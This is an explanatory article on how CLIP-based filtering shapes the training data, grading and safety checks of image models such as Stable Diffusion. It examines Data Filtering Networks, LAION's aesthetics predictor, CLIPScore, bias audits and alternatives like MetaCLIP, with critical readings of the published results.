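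Filtering with CLIP resembles distillation only loosely. In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's outputs for each example. For a model trained on LAION's data, CLIP only decided, before training began, which image-caption pairs to keep. The model learns what the pictures show from the captions, so it can learn things that CLIP hasn't. For example, a pair might pass because CLIP recognises a dog, and the caption might also name the breed.

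A ViT-B/32 trained on LAION's English pairs scored 2.4 points higher on ImageNet than OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which had selected those pairs. A model can therefore be more accurate on ImageNet than the model that filtered its training data. But this is weak evidence about blind spots, because a model can improve on a thousand common categories and still be unable to recognize a subject that the filter removed.

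### A more accurate CLIP model isn't always a better filter

When a filter's flaws carry over into the data, repeatedly filtering with a more accurate model and training the next filter on the result isn't a reliable fix. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) filtered DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs with various CLIP models and trained a new model on each selection. They found that a filter's ImageNet accuracy didn't predict the new model's accuracy. One filter worked as well as OpenAI's CLIP even though its ImageNet accuracy was 30% lower.

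The cleanliness of a filter's own training data mattered more than its ImageNet accuracy. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million image-text pairs from CC12M, a set of web images selected by fixed rules, and gradually replaced them with unfiltered pairs. The filters' ImageNet accuracy fell steadily as the unfiltered share grew, but with even a small unfiltered share, their selections were only slightly better than no filtering.

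A likely reason is that a model trained on bad captions learns to give them high scores, which makes it a poor filter even if it can still rank categories correctly.

Fang and colleagues trained their best filter on 357 million pairs whose captions people had verified, starting from OpenAI's weights. They then trained it further on MS-COCO, Flickr30k (another set of captioned photographs) and ImageNet. Keeping the top 15% of CommonPool gave them a dataset called DFN-2B. The table compares ViT-L/14 models trained on four datasets:

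| Training data | How the pairs were chosen | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | OpenAI's CLIP | 73.1% | 0.601 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | Search queries | 75.5% | 0.617 |
| DataComp-1B | OpenAI's CLIP and similarity to ImageNet | 79.2% | 0.663 |
| DFN-2B | Fang and colleagues' filter | 81.4% | 0.669 |

DFN-2B beat DataComp-1B by 2.2 points on ImageNet but by only 0.006 on the average score. The filter's extra training explains part of the difference. In an experiment on a smaller pool, this training raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%, but the average score only from 0.550 to 0.560.

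This creates a new loop, in which ImageNet's training images shape the filter, the filter selects the data, and the resulting models are tested on ImageNet. The test images are separate, so this isn't cheating, but a high ImageNet score becomes weaker evidence about other subjects. Fang and colleagues deny that their filter performs distillation, because the new models outperform it. This shows that the models learned something the filter hadn't, but they may still have the same gaps.

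OpenAI's weights contributed little. Without them, ImageNet accuracy on the smaller pool was 67.4% instead of 67.8%, and the average score was 0.548 instead of 0.560. Fang and colleagues also trained a filter entirely on public data: CC12M, a smaller set of the same kind, and 15 million Shutterstock pairs. On the pool of 1.28 billion pairs, a model trained on this filter's selection reached 59.1% on ImageNet, compared with 57.8% for OpenAI's filter. So a developer can remove OpenAI's undisclosed training data from this chain without losing accuracy.

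### One encoder at several stages of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion 1 relies on CLIP at three stages. Its training pairs were selected by CLIP score, a CLIP text encoder turns prompts into the vectors that guide image generation, and the safety checker compares the finished image with CLIP vectors that represent concepts.

Mistakes about word order could plausibly pass through several of these stages. Kamath and colleagues' results suggest that CLIP's embeddings often don't record whether a cat is chasing a dog or the reverse, so a CLIP-score filter may accept captions that have the animals the wrong way round. Stable Diffusion receives a separate vector for each fragment of the prompt, so it has more information than the filter, but these vectors come from the same kind of training. If the developer then grades the picture with CLIP, a picture with the animals reversed may get nearly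 the same score as a correct one.

A developer could easily check for this error by generating 200 pictures from such prompts and asking people which animal is chasing the other. If many pictures are wrong but score as high as the correct ones, the CLIP score can't detect the error.

A second safety filter also adds less protection if it shares an encoder with the first. Suppose a developer adds LAION's classifier for sexual content behind the safety checker, and each misses 20% of explicit images. If their mistakes were independent, only 4% (20% × 20%) would get past both. But both can use the same ViT-L/14 embeddings, and if they miss the same images, 20% still get through. Testing each filter alone would not reveal this overlap, so the developer has to label a sample of the images that both accept, or at least run a detector that doesn't use CLIP on them.

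### Whose taste the aesthetics predictor encodes

LAION also used CLIP embeddings to select attractive pictures. Its aesthetics predictor is a linear model that uses an image's embedding to estimate how much people would like the image on a scale from 1 to 10. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues report in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) that Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected this way. Developers still use the predictor to choose training data and to grade generated images.

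If a developer does both with the same predictor, a generator can score well by reproducing the predictor's taste. Taylor and colleagues therefore examined where its ratings came from:

| Source of the images and ratings | Images | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|
| AVA, from an English-language photo contest site | 255,530 | 210 |
| SAC, images generated and rated by AI enthusiasts | 146,372 | 1.2 |
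| LAION-Logos, web images rated by 18 LAION volunteers | 26,730 | 1.5 |

Most images in SAC and LAION-Logos had only one rating, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings in SAC. According to Taylor and colleagues, an early version of Stable Diffusion generated the SAC images, so the generator's output helped determine which pictures later versions were trained on. Christoph Schuhmann, who founded LAION, built the predictor alone. In a video, he said he chose the model by looking at its results and weighted the three sources equally because of his "subjective taste".

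Taylor and colleagues then compared the captions of images scoring at least 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality, with those of LAION's whole aesthetics dataset, which includes only images scoring at least 4.5. Words for women appeared more often than expected by chance in the captions of high-scoring images, and words for men or LGBTQ people less often. Of these captions, 15,706 mentioned women, 102 contained "gay" and 20 contained "lesbian". The comparisons leave out images that scored below 4.5, so they don't measure the predictor's effect on all of LAION-5B.

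The auditors also scored 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5. Here are five of the museum's departments:

| Department | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
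| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor's scores reflect white, Western taste, with Japanese prints as the main exception. The table only partly supports this, because Greek and Roman art had the lowest median of all. Departments full of vases, statues and armour scored low regardless of culture. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a bias toward flat, figurative pictures may explain some of the gap. A fairer test of cultural bias would compare paintings only with paintings.

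The evidence for a preference for realism is stronger. Among 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, 208 of Edouard Cortès's 214 street scenes scored at least 6.5, compared with one of Pablo Picasso's 762 works and none of Salvador Dalí's 479. All three painters were European, so culture can't easily explain the difference.

It is unclear whether this preference comes from the ratings or from CLIP. If CLIP gives most abstract paintings similar embeddings, a linear model could not learn to tell the good ones from the bad, whatever ratings it was trained on. A researcher could find out by training a predictor on the same ratings with a different encoder. To learn how the raters' backgrounds shaped their ratings, researchers would need people with different backgrounds to rate the same pictures.

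### Grading generated images with CLIPScore

Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore, a rescaled cosine similarity, to grade captions. Developers of image generators also use it to grade pictures made for a prompt. It takes little compute, since one consumer graphics card could score about 4,000 pairs a minute in 2021.

CLIPScore matches human judgement well on literal descriptions. Its correlation with one standard set of expert ratings was 51.2 (out of 100), slightly above the best earlier metric's 50.1, and it didn't need human-written captions for comparison. Given a correct caption and a copy with one wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", it scored the correct one higher 87.2% of the time.

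Hessel and colleagues also checked whether CLIP did well only because it had seen the test images in training. They took 250 personal photographs that nobody had posted online, got two machine-written captions for each, and had people vote on which was better. CLIPScore agreed with the majority in 86% of cases, while the people agreed with each other in 93%. But one of the two captioning systems won about 81% of the time, so a program that always picked that system would have come close to CLIPScore without using the images.

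CLIPScore did much worse on captions for news photographs, where it matched people's choices 65% of the time. METEOR, which compares a caption's wording with that of a human-written one, matched them 93% of the time. The test favoured METEOR, because raters had to pick the caption closer to the original. Still, CLIPScore can't measure whether a caption is right about facts that aren't visible, such as why a newspaper photographed a particular dining room.

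Hessel and colleagues warn that metrics like CLIPScore reflect the biases of CLIP's training data. When used to evaluate an image generator, the score could hide any error that CLIP can't detect, and the risk grows if the developer optimises for it. If a developer generates ten pictures per prompt and keeps the one with the highest CLIPScore, the average score must rise or stay the same, even if people like the chosen pictures no better than the others. Asking people to compare the chosen picture with a random one from the same ten would reveal this.

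### Auditors who sort people with CLIP

Hong and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to infer people's gender and race when they audited CLIP-score filtering. If CLIP represents some faces badly, that weakness could both lower a picture's score and cause the audit to misclassify the person's gender or race.

Such errors could make a real gap disappear. Take 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and suppose a filter keeps 200 and 300 of them. The auditor's program labels 200 of the women as men. The measured pass rates depend on which women these are:

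| Labels | Pass rate of "women" | Pass rate of "men" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 10 points |
| 200 women mislabelled at random | 160 of 800 (20%) | 340 of 1,200 (28%) | 8 points |
| 200 women mislabelled, all from discarded pictures | 200 of 800 (25%) | 300 of 1,200 (25%) | None |

Random labeling mistakes only shrink the measured gap between groups, but mistakes concentrated among the discarded pictures can erase it. Hong and colleagues found a smaller gap between men and women with CLIP labels than with labels from Amazon's Rekognition, but the difference is too small to attribute to CLIP, given the uncertainty of both figures.

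An auditor can expose the problem by collecting pictures of people who have stated their own gender and race, then checking whether wrong labels are more common among the pictures the filter discards. Taylor and colleagues avoided the problem by grouping images by caption words and museum records, neither of which requires an encoder.

### Whether the filter predicts social bias

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They tested whether each model's embeddings place one group closer to pleasant things than another. For each word or picture w, they calculated:

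s(w) = average cosine with pleasant items − average cosine with unpleasant items

The size of the bias, d, is the difference between the two groups' average values of s, divided by the standard deviation of s across both groups. If flowers averaged 0.03, insects averaged −0.01 and the standard deviation was 0.04, d would be 1. A positive d means the model shares an association researchers have found in people, such as preferring flowers to insects or European American names to African American ones.

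Each model took 26 such tests. The training dataset predicted d significantly, while the model's architecture, its size and the number of training pairs did not. The table shows how much higher d was for several families of datasets than for CC12M, after allowing for these other factors:

| Dataset family | How the pairs were chosen | Increase in d over CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | Filter trained on checked captions | 0.608 |
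| CommonPool | Several methods | 0.399 |
| DataComp | OpenAI's CLIP and similarity to ImageNet | 0.360 |
| OpenAI | Search queries | 0.351 |
| LAION | OpenAI's CLIP | 0.333 |
| MetaCLIP | Word lists, no filter model | 0.314 |

Ghate and colleagues conclude that filters based on neural networks tend to worsen social bias. The result for DFN is striking, but the rest of the table hardly supports the general claim. LAION was filtered with OpenAI's CLIP, yet its figure is almost the same as that of MetaCLIP, which used no filter model. CC12M may also be an unusually low baseline, because its developers replaced people's names with "person".

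The DFN figure may also overstate social bias. Eight of the 26 tests concern flowers and insects or musical instruments and weapons, and models that perform better on other tasks have higher values of d on these eight. DFN's models perform very well, so part of the 0.608 could reflect harmless associations. A separate figure for the tests on race, gender and age would show whether it does.

The datasets differ in much more than their filters, so this study can't isolate the filter's effect. Running the same tests on the public CommonPool models trained with and without CLIP-score filtering would come closer. The design of the tests also affects the results. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) notes that several earlier studies found the bias measured in CLIP to be highly sensitive to the prompts and class labels used.

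Bias in an encoder doesn't necessarily reach the finished product. *From Global to Local* (2025) examined systems that connect CLIP to a language model whose weights stay fixed. After training, the systems' internal representations converged regardless of which CLIP model they started from, which weakened the link between bias in CLIP and bias in the finished system. The study also found that a CLIP model that is less biased overall can be more biased on a particular part of the data. Developers should therefore measure bias in the finished system, using the kinds of pictures its users will have.

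### Ways out of the loops

Some alternatives to the CLIP score keep the same encoder. For *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025), researchers selected training data with a different statistic, but they computed it from CLIP embeddings, and it didn't outperform the CLIP score. The methods in the next table can remove at least one use of CLIP, though each adds a new dependence:

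| Method | What it can remove | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing by word lists | CLIP as the judge of training data | Wikipedia, a dictionary and unchecked captions | Matching text |
| Filter trained on checked captions | OpenAI's CLIP as the filter | The choices of whoever supplied and checked the captions | Checking captions, training the filter |
| Rewritten captions | Loss of images with bad alt-text | The captioning model's vocabulary and mistakes | Captioning every image |
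| Grading with an unrelated encoder | CLIP as the judge of its own influence | Another model's training data | Scoring every image |
| Human raters | Any encoder as the judge | The raters' tastes and knowledge | Paying people |

**Balancing by word lists.** MetaCLIP, developed at Meta, formalises OpenAI's published description of how it collected CLIP's training data. As Chuang and colleagues explain, a program searches each caption for 500,000 entries from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary database. It keeps every image-caption pair that matches a rare entry and a random share of those that match only common ones. With a limit of 170,000, an entry found in 17 million captions has a sampling probability of 1% (170,000 / 17,000,000), while one found in 5,000 captions has a probability of 100%.

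This removes OpenAI's CLIP from the selection, so CLIP's failure to recognise a dish no longer matters if the dish's name is on the word list. But the program checks only the caption, so a caption containing "bicycle" counts as a match even if the picture shows a cat.

In Fang and colleagues' comparison, a ViT-H/14 (a larger model than ViT-L/14) trained on MetaCLIP's data scored 80.5% on ImageNet, while one trained on a larger DFN dataset scored 83.4%. The comparison lists different image resolutions for the two models, so the gap doesn't reflect only the difference between the two methods.

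MetaCLIP 2 extends the word lists to more than 300 languages. Each language needs its own list because, for example, "mit" is an ordinary word in German but the name of a university in English. Each language also needs its own limit, which the researchers set so that rare entries account for about 6% of matches, as in English.

Adding the other languages raised English ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 81.3% with ViT-H/14. It still lowered English accuracy with the smaller ViT-L/14, so a developer needs a larger model and longer training to get the benefit. The method also depends on a language detector and on how well Wikipedia covers each language.

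**Filters trained on checked captions.** Fang and colleagues estimate that training their filter cost less than a fiftieth as much as training the final CLIP model. That estimate excludes the cost of having people verify 357 million captions, and the verified collection isn't public. Their filter trained on public data is therefore the more realistic option for most developers. It doesn't rely on OpenAI's encoder, but its standard for a good caption comes partly from Shutterstock. Ghate and colleagues' figure for DFN is also a reason to test any such filter for social bias before using it.

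*Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) lists cleaning up captions among the ways to train CLIP with less data. But rewriting captions often reintroduces CLIP's influence. Schuhmann and colleagues mention that BLIP was trained on a subset of LAION-5B, which was filtered with CLIP. Its successor, BLIP2, uses a CLIP image encoder, according to Fang and colleagues. If that encoder doesn't recognise a regional dish, the new caption will probably call it "a bowl of food". A developer can check for this by comparing how often specific names appear in the old and new captions.

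An OpenCLIP model trained on LAION's data isn't an independent grader for a CLIP-filtered model, because LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to choose the training pairs. Google's SigLIP is a better candidate, since Chuang and colleagues trace its data to Google Image Search, but that collection is private, so outsiders can't check what it leaves out. If CLIP and SigLIP rank a set of pictures differently, at least one is wrong, and people can check the pictures ranked differently first. Even if the rankings match, both encoders could have the same gap, since both were trained on captioned pictures from the web.

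**Human raters.** People can judge word order, rare subjects and appeal without an encoder, but their judgements depend on who they are, as the aesthetics predictor shows. Keeping the individual ratings also helps. According to Taylor and colleagues, the photographs in AVA that divided raters most were often unconventional. LAION's predictor learned only from average ratings, which can be the same for a picture that everyone rated 5 and one that half the raters loved and half hated.
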